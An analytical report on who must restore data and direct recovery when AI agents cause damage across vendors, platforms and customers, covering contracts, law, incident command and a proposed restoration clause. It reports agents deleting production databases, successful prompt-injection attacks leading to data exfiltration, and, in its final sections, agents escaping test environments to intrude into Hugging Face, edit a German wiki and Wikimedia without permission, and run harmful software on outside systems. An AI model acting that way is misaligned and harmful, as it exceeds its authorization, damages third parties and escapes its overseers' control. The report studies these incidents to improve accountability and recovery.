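Companies along the chain can also make promises that don't match. Suppose the booking company guarantees the rental firms that it will restore lost data within eight hours, but the platform takes 48 hours to restore it. The booking company has missed its deadline by 40 hours, but the platform has broken no promise because it never committed to a recovery time. The booking company should either get a matching promise from the platform or keep a backup that it can restore by itself within eight hours, which is more realistic for most small companies.

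A customer who buys access to Anthropic's models through Amazon Bedrock, an AWS cloud service, has one set of terms for the model and another for the service running it. Anthropic accepts no responsibility for Bedrock. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* reproduces Anthropic's terms for these customers. Neither set of terms requires the two companies to work together on a recovery.

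Shopping agents involve even more separate agreements. A developer who connects an app to ChatGPT accepts OpenAI's *App Developer Terms*. A shop that supplies its product list accepts OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service*, which limit OpenAI's total liability to $1,000. The buyer has accepted OpenAI's service terms and probably the shop's conditions of sale. If the app gets an order wrong, the buyer, the developer and the shop may all have a contract with OpenAI, but returning the goods depends on the buyer's contract with the shop.

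### Why vendors limit their promises

Anthropic tells consumers that it wouldn't offer the service on these terms without limits on its liability, and its business terms call those limits "an essential basis of the bargain". Vercel likewise describes its limits as a way of dividing risk between the parties.

Vendors have a sound economic reason to limit their liability for lost data. A vendor that charges $400 a month doesn't know whether a database holds a hobby project or a hospital's appointments. If it had to pay for any loss, it would have to charge everyone as if their data were the most valuable, or inspect what customers store. The customer knows what its data is worth and can usually copy it cheaply. A single fault could also hit thousands of customers on the same day, which makes unlimited liability hard to insure.

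Another reason Vercel gives is that it can't establish afterward which of a tool's actions the customer knew about. That is believable, because a request with a valid key looks the same whether a person approved it or an agent sent it on its own. Some customers would also falsely deny knowing about an action if Vercel had to pay whenever they did.

These arguments justify limits on damages, particularly when the customer's own agent made the mistake. They are much weaker against the narrower duty proposed for CoSAI's tables, which is to look for a copy of the data, preserve it and reply by a deadline. A platform can estimate the staff time this takes and charge for it, whatever the data is worth, so it is hard to defend leaving the duty out of standard terms.

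Larger customers can negotiate their terms. Railway invites them to contact its sales team for a service-level agreement on databases, and AWS and OpenAI sign separate agreements with some customers. A company the size of PocketOS has less bargaining power, but it can compare vendors' recovery terms before choosing one.

### The OVHcloud rulings on promised backups

When a vendor does promise a backup, a court may hold it to the wording. In March 2021 a fire destroyed a Strasbourg data center owned by OVHcloud, a French cloud company. France Bati Courtage, a small business, had rented a server there and paid extra for automatic backups. OVHcloud's terms described the backups as physically isolated from the infrastructure that ran the server, but they were in the same building and were destroyed in the fire.

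The commercial court in Lille ruled for France Bati Courtage in January 2023. OVHcloud argued that storing the backups on separate equipment was enough. The court held that a customer could expect physically isolated backups to survive a disaster that destroyed the original, and it ordered OVHcloud to pay roughly €100,000. It did not apply the contract's limit on damages because it considered the clause unfairly one-sided. In March, the same court ruled for a second customer, Bluepad, which had also lost its backups.

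A lower court made these decisions under French law, and another court could disagree, especially about the limit on damages. They still show why the wording of a backup promise matters. The customers won because the contract described a particular quality of the backup that OVHcloud failed to provide. A customer of Vercel, which promises only "regular backups", would have a weaker claim if the copies were unusable.

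The rulings are less useful for agents' mistakes because OVHcloud's customers had done nothing to cause the fire. An agent with a valid token could delete both a server and its backups even if the backups were in another country, and OVHcloud would still have kept its promise. A clause meant to cover agents' mistakes has to require that backups be kept under separate credentials as well as in a separate location.

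### Where the law overrides or fills the contract

European financial companies can't leave recovery to a vendor's standard terms. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers, payment companies and others to have a backup policy, set recovery times and recovery points, and test restoration periodically. When they restore data with their own systems, those systems must be physically and logically separate from the source. The logical separation would help against an agent, because a credential for the live system shouldn't give it access to the system used for restoration.

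Under DORA, these companies' contracts must also require technology suppliers to assist when an incident involves their service, either free or at a price agreed beforehand. This is closer to a duty to restore data than anything in the five contracts above. An agent's unplanned deletion of live data would probably count as an incident, even though the command was valid. But "assist" is vague, and a supplier might satisfy it by sending logs. A bank that wants the supplier to search the supplier's own disaster copies should put that in the contract. PocketOS would have had no right to assistance under DORA because it served car rental firms in the United States.

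The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which covers more businesses, requires organizations that handle personal data, and the suppliers that process it for them, to take security measures suited to the risk. Where appropriate, these include the ability to restore access to the data in good time after an incident. A booking database contains personal data, so in a European version of the PocketOS case this duty would apply to the deployer and perhaps to the platform. The regulation sets no deadline in hours and leaves the two companies to decide which of them restores what.

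The EU Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, is meant to make it easier to change cloud providers. Contracts must give a departing customer at least 30 days to retrieve its data after the period allowed for the move. Vercel's general terms let it delete everything immediately on termination, which is hard to reconcile with that requirement. The act also makes certain one-sided terms unenforceable between businesses, including any that exclude liability for gross negligence in data-related duties. It doesn't require a provider to recover data that the customer's agent has already deleted.

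US law has an undo rule for some electronic mistakes, but it protects people dealing with someone else's software. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under section 10, an individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent can cancel the resulting transaction if the program gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The individual must report the mistake promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning anything received, and not have benefited from what they received. The parties can't remove this right by contract.

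A person who types 400 instead of 40 into a chair manufacturer's ordering bot could use this rule if the bot never showed the order for confirmation. A furniture shop whose agent mistakenly orders 400 chairs probably could not, because no individual made the error and the agent belonged to the buyer. The shop would have to rely on the contract and on the general law of mistake, which rarely helps a buyer when the seller had no reason to suspect an error.

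This helps explain why Vercel's terms have customers agree that their outside tools count as electronic agents under this act. The act recognizes that such programs can form contracts even when no person reviewed what they did. By having customers accept the label, Vercel makes it harder for them to argue later that only the software agreed to a purchase. This reading is an inference, and the clause is new. In any case, the rule cancels transactions, so it would not help recover a database.

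### Wording for a restoration clause

The following proposed clause would write the duty to search, preserve and answer into a contract between a deployer and a platform. It would apply even when the deployer's own agent caused the loss.

The times are based on Railway's current 48-hour retention window. If a customer notices a Friday-evening deletion on Sunday morning, a platform that responds within an hour will still be in time to stop the copies from expiring. A company with a shorter window would need to respond faster. The dollar amounts are placeholders.

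1. **Trigger.** This clause applies when the Customer reports that a person or program using the Customer's credentials has deleted or changed Customer Data by mistake. It applies regardless of who was at fault and whether the Provider's systems worked as designed.
2. **Contact.** The Provider will staff an emergency contact at all hours, which the Customer can reach without logging in to the affected account. The Customer will name at least two people who may request a restoration. The parties will agree in advance how the Provider confirms their identity, and no program may make or approve the request.
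3. **Time.** Within one hour of the report, the Provider will stop the deletion or expiry of every copy that may contain the data. Within four hours, it will tell the Customer whether it has a usable copy and when it made that copy. Within 24 hours of the Customer's written approval, it will restore the copy. For each day that it misses a deadline, the Provider will credit the Customer with one month's fees, and these credits will not count toward any limit on liability.
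4. **Scope.** The Provider will search all copies under its control, including copies that the Customer cannot see. It will restore the data to a separate location and will not overwrite newer data unless the Customer agrees in writing. The Provider does not promise that a usable copy exists, except where the Customer has paid for a backup that should contain the data.
5. **Cost.** The Provider will search for copies and preserve them free of charge. It may charge $200 an hour for the restoration, up to $5,000, unless its own error caused the loss.
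6. **Test.** Once a year, the parties will restore a sample of Customer Data, starting with a call to the emergency contact. The Provider will record how long each step took and how old the restored data was, and will give the Customer the results within ten days. The Customer will continue to keep its own backups, under credentials that its agents cannot use.

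## Who directs the response when several organizations are involved

A contract can require a platform to look for a copy of lost data, but somebody still has to direct the people who respond. Otherwise a deployer's engineers may rebuild a database while the platform's staff are restoring it. Emergency services have worked on this problem for more than fifty years, and many software companies have adopted their solution.

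### From wildfires to incident command

In 1970, wildfires in California killed 16 people, destroyed 700 structures and burned more than half a million acres in 13 days. The agencies fighting them tried to cooperate but had trouble communicating and coordinating, according to FIRESCOPE's *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System*. The US Forest Service's *Incident Command System (ICS)* reports that agencies in that period had incompatible radios, used different terms and did almost no joint planning. Nobody was sure who had authority over whom or, probably worst of all, what the response was trying to achieve.

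In 1971, Congress funded research into a better system. State and local fire agencies joined the Forest Service in the project, called FIRESCOPE, and in 1976 they agreed on common terms and procedures. The Los Angeles Fire Department adopted the resulting incident command system in 1978. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) published a national system in 2004 and revised it in 2008 and 2017. The national system grew out of this earlier work, according to FEMA's *Course Introduction*.

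The system normally puts one person, the incident commander, in charge of the whole response. The commander sets objectives and priorities and approves a plan. Section chiefs run operations, planning, logistics and finance. Everyone reports to one designated supervisor, so nobody should receive conflicting orders. A liaison officer works with organizations that help but don't direct the response. The commander may have a deputy, who must be ready to take over at any time.

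When a fire spreads from a city into a national forest, one commander isn't enough because the city and forest agencies can't take over each other's responsibilities. FEMA's *Unified Command* explains that the agencies can then form a unified command, which has no single commander. Their representatives agree on one set of objectives and one action plan, while each agency keeps authority over its own staff and other resources.

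### How software companies adapted the system

Google based its own incident management on this system. In an invented example from Google's *Managing Incidents*, an engineer is trying to save a failing service when a colleague makes a well-meant change without telling her, and the remaining servers crash. To prevent this, Google lets only the operations team change a system during an incident. The commander assigns roles and keeps a shared record of events. Someone else handles communication, and a planner tracks temporary changes so that the team can reverse them later.

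At the end of a shift, the outgoing commander explicitly names the new one and stays on the call until that person accepts. Google also recommends declaring an incident early. One of its teams declares one if it needs a second team's help, if customers can see the outage, or if an hour of concentrated work hasn't solved the problem. An agent's deletion on another company's platform would usually meet the first condition immediately, because undoing it would require that company's help.

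PagerDuty's *Incident Commander*, a guide from a company that sells incident-response software, makes the commander the highest-ranking person on the call, whatever their usual job. The commander gives each task to a named person, sets a time limit and checks that the person has understood, but doesn't carry out repairs. PagerDuty warns against asking "Can someone..." because everyone may wait for somebody else to volunteer.

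PagerDuty also advises commanders that a wrong decision is better than none. This advice suits outages better than restorations, because restoring the wrong copy can erase later work. A commander who is unsure should have the copy restored to a separate location first.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is less prescriptive. Its current guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), only suggests that organizations consider naming a lead for each incident. It puts more emphasis on outside help. When NIST published the previous version in 2012, organizations usually recovered within a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months and involves suppliers, cloud providers and other third parties.

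### Where a commander's authority ends

Nelson and colleagues note that organizations coordinating a response are usually "peers without authority over each other". For example, an incident commander at PagerDuty can remove the company's chief executive from a call but can't give orders to a cloud provider's engineer.

Google's *Incident Response* describes an outage in which customers in Europe couldn't create new clusters, the groups of servers on which they run software. After more than three hours, the team traced the problem to a corrupt software package that seemed to come from Docker Hub, a service outside Google. The incident commander assigned people to pursue two options: getting someone at Docker to fix the package, and having Google's systems fetch it from elsewhere.

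The corrupt copy turned out to be in Google's own storage. The commander paged the responsible on-call engineer at 11:37 a.m., and the engineer's team deleted the copy by 11:59. The outage lasted six hours and 40 minutes, but the fix took only 22 minutes once the commander found the right colleagues.

Alexey Grigorev of DataTalks.Club, by contrast, waited most of a day for AWS to restore a snapshot that AWS staff had already found. Restoring a deleted snapshot is probably harder than removing a corrupt file, so authority may explain only part of the difference. But Grigorev could only ask the support desk for help, and couldn't page AWS's internal team or give it a deadline.

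Nelson and colleagues recommend deciding beforehand who directs the response. The contract should define the provider's responsibilities, including when the provider may act on the customer's behalf, and the customer's response team should know what the contract allows.

### An agent incident step by step

Suppose a group of dental clinics uses an agent to tidy its appointment calendar. The agent runs on its vendor's servers, and the calendar is on a booking platform. At 9:00 on a Monday, the agent mistakes next month's appointments for duplicates and starts canceling four a minute. A messaging company automatically texts the patient after each cancellation. Many real agents have similar connections.

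| Step | Who must act | What the clinics' commander can do |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Clinic staff, often after a patient calls | Investigate |
| Halt | Agent vendor, or the clinics if they have a stop button | Order it or ask the vendor |
| Preserve logs and copies | Vendor, booking platform and messaging company | Ask all three |
| Revoke access | Clinics' account administrator, or the booking platform | Order it or ask the platform |
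| Restore or compensate | Clinics decide; the platform restores | Decide, then ask |
| Notify | Clinics tell patients and suppliers | Order it |
| Verify | Clinics and booking platform | Order staff checks and ask for the platform's |

**Detect.** By 9:20, the agent has canceled 80 appointments, and several patients have called to ask why. A receptionist reports the calls to the practice manager, who declares an incident and becomes commander until someone else takes over.

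The manager stops the agent at 9:25, after 100 cancellations. Responders to a hack sometimes let the intruder continue in an isolated system so they can gather evidence, though Nelson and colleagues warn that waiting to stop the intruder can be dangerous. There is little reason to let a malfunctioning agent continue when its logs already show what it did. Pausing the agent is safer than closing its session, because closing the session could discard the list of completed steps.

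The manager asks the vendor, the booking platform and the messaging company to keep their records and suspend any automatic deletion. The vendor has the agent's instructions and a log of its actions, the booking platform has the canceled appointments, and the messaging company has a record of which texts arrived. These records will help with the repair and with any later dispute about its cost.

The clinics' administrator revokes the agent's access by disconnecting it from the calendar. Preserving the logs comes first because disconnecting a service can remove access to them, but revocation shouldn't wait more than a few minutes. If nobody can halt the agent, revocation should come first.

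Restoring the whole calendar to 8:59 would erase every booking made since then. Nelson and colleagues advise considering precision as well as speed, for example by asking whether to restore only the affected files. The platform could likewise restore individual appointments. If other patients have already taken ten of the slots, it can put back 90 appointments, and the clinics can offer the other ten patients new times. Before the platform starts, someone should turn off the automatic texts, which could confuse patients further.

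Patients who received a cancellation text won't know their appointment is back until the clinics contact them. The manager should also tell the vendor about the mistake, because its agent may be repeating it elsewhere. European clinics may have to report the loss of patient data to a regulator within 72 hours, unless the loss is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk.

Staff compare the agent's log with the calendar, account for all 100 appointments, and check that the agent no longer has access. Nelson and colleagues recommend checking backups before using them and restored systems before putting them back into service.

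### Where the time went at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club

In both deletions, the agent had finished before anyone could halt it. The table counts time from the deletion.

| Milestone | PocketOS | DataTalks.Club |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer notices | Within ten minutes | Within minutes |
| Deployer contacts platform | Within ten minutes, on X | About an hour |
| Platform confirms a copy | More than 30 hours | About 90 minutes |
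| Platform restores the data | About two days | 23 to 24 hours |

The deployers' own steps took an hour or less. PocketOS then spent most of the weekend waiting to learn whether Railway had a usable copy, although the restoration took only 30 minutes. A contact at Railway with the authority to restore the data could have saved PocketOS more than a day.

DataTalks.Club reached that point much faster, but at least 21 of its 24 hours came after AWS had confirmed the snapshot, so an earlier contact would have saved little time. Grigorev needed someone at AWS who could speed up the internal work or at least explain the delay.

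His call with an AWS engineer was the closest either case came to a unified command, but it ended when AWS said it needed more time and would follow up.

While AWS investigated, Grigorev rebuilt other parts of his infrastructure and created an empty database in case a restoration became possible, according to alexeyondata. He later had to delete the empty database without confusing it with the restored one. Google's planning role is partly meant to track temporary changes like this.

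### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

A vendor can withdraw its own mistake within minutes and still leave its customers with days of repairs, as the US security company CrowdStrike did in a 2024 outage that was not caused by an AI agent.

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers running its Falcon software. The file supplied 21 values where the software expected 20, and the mismatch made Windows crash. CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Computers that connected after that were unaffected. CrowdStrike's customer alert, *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024), explained how to tell the good file from the bad one by its timestamp.

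By then, more than eight million devices had crashed, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Many couldn't stay running long enough to download the corrected file. Technicians had to start these computers in a recovery mode and delete the bad file by hand. Those with encrypted disks often also needed a recovery key.

CrowdStrike introduced automated repair methods on 22 July, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). More than 97% of its Windows sensors were online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, compared with the week before the outage. These figures show that computers were reconnecting, but the businesses using them may not have fully recovered.

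CrowdStrike contained the problem by withdrawing the file, which it controlled, but its customers controlled the computers, administrator passwords and recovery keys needed for the repair. CrowdStrike sent staff to help them, but it couldn't order an airline's technicians to repair a particular check-in desk first. At PocketOS, by contrast, the platform had what it needed for the repair and the customer didn't.

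An agent vendor could face the same problem if an update made its coding agent delete files on customers' laptops. The vendor could withdraw the update centrally, but each customer would have to restore its own files. Before the outage, CrowdStrike's customers could delay new versions of the software but not these configuration files. CrowdStrike has since let customers control how they receive the configuration files too.

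### Unified command for agent incidents

Unified command seems to suit agent incidents because no single company can direct the whole response, but the companies first have to decide who belongs in it. After a chemical spill in California's Sacramento River in 1991, responders asked a roomful of people which of them thought they should be in charge, and more than 60 raised their hands, according to Fire Engineering's *UNIFIED COMMAND AT WILDFIRES*. The final command had five members, and the others assisted. The five were the incident commander who had arrived first, a representative of the sheriff, and representatives of three environmental and wildlife agencies.

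A similar rule for agents would include only organizations that have to make a decision about the recovery. In the dental clinic case, those are the clinics and the booking platform. The agent vendor and messaging company can supply logs without joining, and the model developer would rarely have a role.

The comparison with fire agencies is weak because public agencies have a legal duty to respond to emergencies in their area, while a platform usually has no such duty to its customers. A company that expects a lawsuit may also hesitate to share logs that show its own mistakes. The companies therefore need to agree on the arrangement in advance.

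A joint runbook, a short set of agreed instructions, is a good start. The clinics' runbook would cover who can halt the agent, how the platform restores individual appointments, and when to turn off automatic texts. It should also name a meeting place that doesn't depend on the affected systems. The Google team that maintains Google Docs, for example, keeps its incident notes in a different product so it can still read them if Docs fails.

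The runbook needs a named contact at the platform who is authorized to start a restoration. The person can change with each shift as long as the phone number stays the same. DataTalks.Club's experience suggests that a contact who can only open a support ticket adds little.

Shared logs are useful only if the companies can match their entries. The clinics' agent canceled an appointment every 15 seconds, so if the vendor's clock were 20 seconds ahead of the platform's, matching by time could pair the wrong entries. The companies can avoid this by both recording the same identifier for each request. They also need to limit what they share, because the logs contain patients' names.

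Drills show whether the arrangement works. PagerDuty causes faults in its own systems every week so that employees can practice responding, according to its contribution to Google's *Incident Response*. Few platforms would do that with every customer, so an annual restoration test, like the one in the proposed contract clause, is more realistic. The clinics could run this test on invented appointments.

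Evidence that joint preparation helps is limited. Google reports that planning and regular practice reduced its average recovery time but gives no figures. Its teams also work within one company, where a commander can page any of them. Joint preparation would probably have helped PocketOS, but nobody has measured its effect on agent incidents across several companies.

### Official and industry guidance on AI incidents

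Current guidance on AI incidents deals mostly with security, reporting and stopping a system. NIST's 2025 guide mentions AI only once, in a list of risks to consider alongside cybersecurity. All seven of its example incidents involve an attacker.

An agent's mistake may not count as an incident under the guide. One part of its definition requires harm "without lawful authority", and the clinics had given their agent permission to cancel appointments. The other part covers violations of security or acceptable-use policies. A deployer can therefore make its response plan cover agents' mistakes by writing a policy that limits what its agents may do.

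NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework calls for ways to deactivate AI systems that behave unexpectedly, contingency plans for failures in third-party AI, and documented processes for recovering from incidents. It applies to many kinds of organization but doesn't specify who may order a restoration on another company's systems.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a playbook in January 2025 for companies and government agencies to voluntarily share information about AI security incidents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators, but a small company's lost database would probably not qualify. Neither the playbook nor the Act is designed to get data restored during a weekend outage.

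Among industry groups, CoSAI comes closest to addressing incidents that involve several companies. It advises organizations to write incident playbooks in the second month of adopting its framework, then hold practice discussions and test coordination with vendors in the third.

CoSAI is less specific about who should be in command. Its framework includes a sample incident-planning prompt for having an AI model create "an incident command structure", but doesn't provide a finished one. Deployers could use the prompt to get a first draft, but the companies named in that draft would still have to agree to their roles.

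### Whether people can respond fast enough

Agents can do damage faster than people can convene an incident command, as PocketOS's nine-second deletion showed, so containment has to be at least partly automatic. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organizations consider authorizing their internet and cloud providers to contain certain incidents automatically on their behalf.

For the dental clinics, the booking platform could pause the agent after 20 cancellations in an hour. This limit would have stopped the agent at 9:05, leaving 20 appointments to repair instead of 100. It would also stop the agent when a snowstorm closed a clinic and the cancellations were genuine, so an employee would need a quick way to override the limit.

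People have more time to organize the recovery, which took about two days at PocketOS. Recovery is harder to automate safely, because someone may have to choose between restoring an old appointment and keeping a new patient who has taken the same slot.

### Whether vendors can join every response

For ordinary mistakes, even a vendor with thousands of customers may be able to join a separate command for each one, because it needs to provide only an authorized contact. If a platform has 100,000 customers and one in a thousand needs help each month, it would handle 100 incidents a month, or about three a day. At one hour each, the contacts would spend about three hours a day on them, in addition to the restoration work.

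The objection is much stronger when one fault affects everyone. If a faulty update caused the same agent to damage 5,000 customers' data in one morning, the vendor would need 5,000 hours to spend an hour on each. It should instead run a single incident command of its own, publish regular updates and develop an automated repair, while each customer directs the work on its own systems.

The vendor may also be the first to recognize that many separate mistakes have the same cause. Nelson and colleagues note that service providers can detect malicious activity earlier by comparing events across customers, and can sometimes protect other customers before it reaches them. The same method could reveal a malfunctioning agent. A vendor that received reports from three clinics before 9:30 could pause the agent at the other clinics without joining any of the clinics' calls.

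## Corrections that no party owns

A well-organized response can still stall at a step that no company has to carry out. The table below divides the response to an agent's mistake into eight tasks and uses three letters to mark each party's position:

- **A (able):** the party has the copy, login or information that the task needs.
- **P (permitted):** it has the authority to carry out the task.
- **O (obliged):** a contract or law requires it to.

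Brackets mean the answer depends on the product, the settings or the contract. The marks apply to a business that accepts standard terms, runs an agent on its own computers and keeps its data on a cloud platform. A European bank, for example, would have more duties. The marks are a judgment based on the contracts and cases described so far.

| Task | Deployer | Agent vendor | Model developer | Platform | Counterparties |
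|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the damage | A P (O) | (A) (P) | – | (A) P | (A) P |
| Halt the agent | A P (O) | (A) P | (A) P | – | – |
| Revoke its access | A P (O) | (A) (P) | – | A P | – |
| Keep a copy | A P O | – | – | A P | (A) P |
| Restore the data | (A) P (O) | – | – | (A) (P) | – |
| Compensate | (A) P (O) | – | – | (A) (P) | (A) (P) |
| Notify those affected | (A) P (O) | (A) P | – | (A) (P) | – |
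| Verify the repair | (A) P | (A) (P) | – | (A) P | (A) P |

A gap is a task that no party is both able and obliged to perform. Only the deployer's duty to keep a copy has all three letters without brackets, so any other task can become a gap if the settings or contract are wrong.

Some gaps do little harm because a deployer will usually halt its own agent and check its own database even if nobody requires it to. The five gaps below are more serious, either because the party that could help has little reason to do so or because nobody can fully undo the damage.

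### A copy that the provider need not restore

When the only usable copy belongs to the platform, standard terms don't even entitle the deployer to an answer. Railway restored PocketOS's data anyway, though eleven days earlier one of its employees had told another customer that a similar deletion was permanent.

Part of the difference may be that Jer Crane's public posts reached Railway's chief executive. The other customer's copy may also have been unusable. But when recovery depends on goodwill, it favors customers who can attract attention or, like Alexey Grigorev, pay for faster support.

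Platforms have good reasons not to guarantee every restoration. If they also reject the narrower duty to look for a copy and report back, they could state in their terms that they never search their disaster copies for individual customers. Customers would then know to rely entirely on their own backups.

### Customers without a contract with the platform

The OECD lists both businesses and consumers among those affected by the PocketOS deletion. Neither the car rental firms nor their customers had a contract with Railway covering that database, so they depended on PocketOS to ask Railway for the data.

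Giving every rental firm a right to demand restoration from the platform would create new problems. The platform may not know which records belong to which firm, and dozens of firms could make conflicting requests. The platform would also have to check that callers were not impostors seeking renters' personal details. A single request through the deployer is usually better, unless the deployer is slow, insolvent or locked out of its account.

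A more practical solution is to give each firm its own copy of its bookings. Suppose a booking company serves 60 firms, each with 300 upcoming bookings of about one kilobyte. A nightly export would take about 300 kilobytes per firm, or 18 megabytes in total. After a deletion on Friday, a firm with Thursday night's file would still have most of Saturday's bookings. It would have to protect the personal data in that file, but it could serve its customers without waiting for two other companies.

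### Messages that outsiders have already read

A sender's options after a disclosure depend on what information got out. After the Salesloft Drift theft, Cloudflare replaced its own exposed tokens and warned customers to replace theirs. But nobody can replace a patient's diagnosis, and even if a recipient promises to delete an email that contains one, the sender can't verify that every copy is gone.

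Requiring someone to recall the message would therefore achieve little, so the agent's permission to send it matters more. Waghmare and Sufi tested a guard against such sending. Once an agent has read data during a session, it needs explicit permission for any call that could send data out, unless every destination is on a pre-approved list.

They applied the guard to 2,158 recorded runs of agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much older model than today's. In 29 runs, an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. The guard would have asked for permission before that action in all 29 runs, while a simpler rule based on whether a call reads or writes would have done so in 18. The guard caught the other 11 only because it treats web browsing as a possible leak, which some deployers would find too strict.

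The recordings can't show whether a person would have refused permission. An approved list wouldn't stop an agent from sending the wrong file to the right customer.

### Restorations that would erase later work

Standard terms don't require a platform to merge an old copy with genuine work done since the mistake, and the platform usually couldn't tell which later entries to keep. Waghmare and Sufi's software likewise leaves backups, merging and conflict checks to whoever deploys it.

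Sometimes the deleted record and the newer one are both right. Suppose a deleted database showed that Ana had booked a van for Thursday. While the record was missing, the rental firm promised the same van to Ben. A program can detect the conflict, but someone has to decide who gets the van and find the other customer a replacement.

The rental firm should make that decision because it knows its vehicles and customers. If the software company's agent caused the conflict, the software company should pay for the replacement. The two companies could agree on a rule beforehand, such as giving the van to whoever booked first.

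Merging isn't always worth the trouble. If staff made 40 entries after the deletion and each takes three minutes to retype, they can restore the old copy and re-enter all 40 in two hours. To make that possible, they should keep a separate list of new entries until the platform confirms whether it has a copy.

### Organizations that agents entered during tests

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had left test environments and entered other organizations' systems. Those organizations had not agreed to take part in the tests, so no contract for the tests assigned responsibility for repairs. The table includes related cases that became known later.

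| Who the agents affected | Who ran the agents | Who found the activity | Who repaired the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | OpenAI | Hugging Face and OpenAI | Hugging Face, later with OpenAI |
| Accounts on at least four other services | OpenAI | OpenAI | Not named |
| Three unnamed organizations | Anthropic | Anthropic | Two with Anthropic's help; unclear for the third |
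| DseWiki, a German programming wiki | OpenAI | Outside researchers | Not named |
| Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia | Probably OpenAI | Wikimedia | Not named |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how its staff stopped the intrusion, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the exposed credentials. They also advised users to replace their access tokens. Hugging Face did not yet know whose agent was responsible. Its staff tried to analyze the evidence with commercial AI models, but the models' safety rules blocked the requests, so the staff used an open model on their own computers.

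OpenAI identified its models as the source on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). It then worked with Hugging Face on the investigation and repair, and gave it special access to OpenAI's models for defense. Neither company said in its statement who paid for the repair.

The organizations affected by Anthropic's incidents had less chance to protect themselves. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the earliest incidents dated to April, but the company identified them only in late July. On 27 July it notified all three organizations and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. The two organizations it managed to reach had not noticed the incidents, and Anthropic began helping them with repairs. It was still trying to reach the third on 30 July.

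The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the organizations. According to Anthropic's own post, a model gained access to several hundred rows of live data at one of them. That organization's customers must depend on it to tell them whether the data was theirs. Harmful software from another test ran on 15 outside systems. One belonged to a security company, but Anthropic doesn't identify the owners of the rest.

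The DseWiki case shows the limits of voluntary notification. *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports about 18,000 messages from agents that had permission to read the site but not to post there. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports more than 15,000 edits in May and June, which went undetected until late August. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, according to *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Nolan, 2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks.

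Wikimedia investigated its own sites after learning of the other cases. It found unapproved edits, mostly on pages that general readers don't see, and believes OpenAI ran the agents that made them. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) adds that the agents' traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May, though Wikimedia found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data.

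In these cases, the company running the agent often had the best records of what happened but no authority to repair someone else's systems. The affected organization had that authority but might not know that anything was wrong. A workable duty would therefore require the company to notify the affected organization, provide the relevant logs and pay reasonable repair costs, while the affected organization controls the repair.

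Companies can object that they already do much of this voluntarily. Anthropic notified its victims three days after identifying the incidents. OpenAI argues that the industry lacks a standard for disclosing such cases and is developing its own. But an organization that never hears about an intrusion can't benefit from a voluntary offer of help.

### What regulators and courts can require

In October the European Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Commission executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the requests covered issues such as security, external evaluation and monitoring, but she did not mention repairs for victims.

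Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. The act exempts research, so legal experts question whether it covers incidents during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. Even if the Commission wins that argument, a fine wouldn't repay Hugging Face for rebuilding its machines.

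The reporting rules don't ensure that the victim is told either. Nolan writes that developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the AI Office within 15 days, or within two days for the most severe. Nolan found no US law that required OpenAI to disclose such incidents.

Two lawsuits in California seek to hold OpenAI responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology filed one in September. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), that suit relies partly on a state law that bars defendants from arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI calls the case meritless.

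California's attorney general filed the other suit in November. *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California* (Farrell, 2026) reports that the state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and pay penalties. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the state had singled out the company over problems that other AI developers share.

Hugging Face is not the plaintiff in either case. California's computer crime law also lets the owner of a system sue for its losses, including the cost of checking whether an intruder changed anything. But the owner has to show that the defendant acted knowingly, which OpenAI could dispute. Even if the claim succeeded, the owner would receive the money only after doing the repair.

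### How often agents cause damage

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells security products for AI, so it benefits from drawing attention to the problem. Calculating a rate would require the total number of tasks agents performed, and the count may miss incidents that companies never disclosed.

Anthropic's review found six affected runs among 141,006 in which its models could have obtained internet access, or about one in 23,500. This rate doesn't apply to ordinary use, because the tests asked models to break into systems and Anthropic had switched off the usual safeguards.

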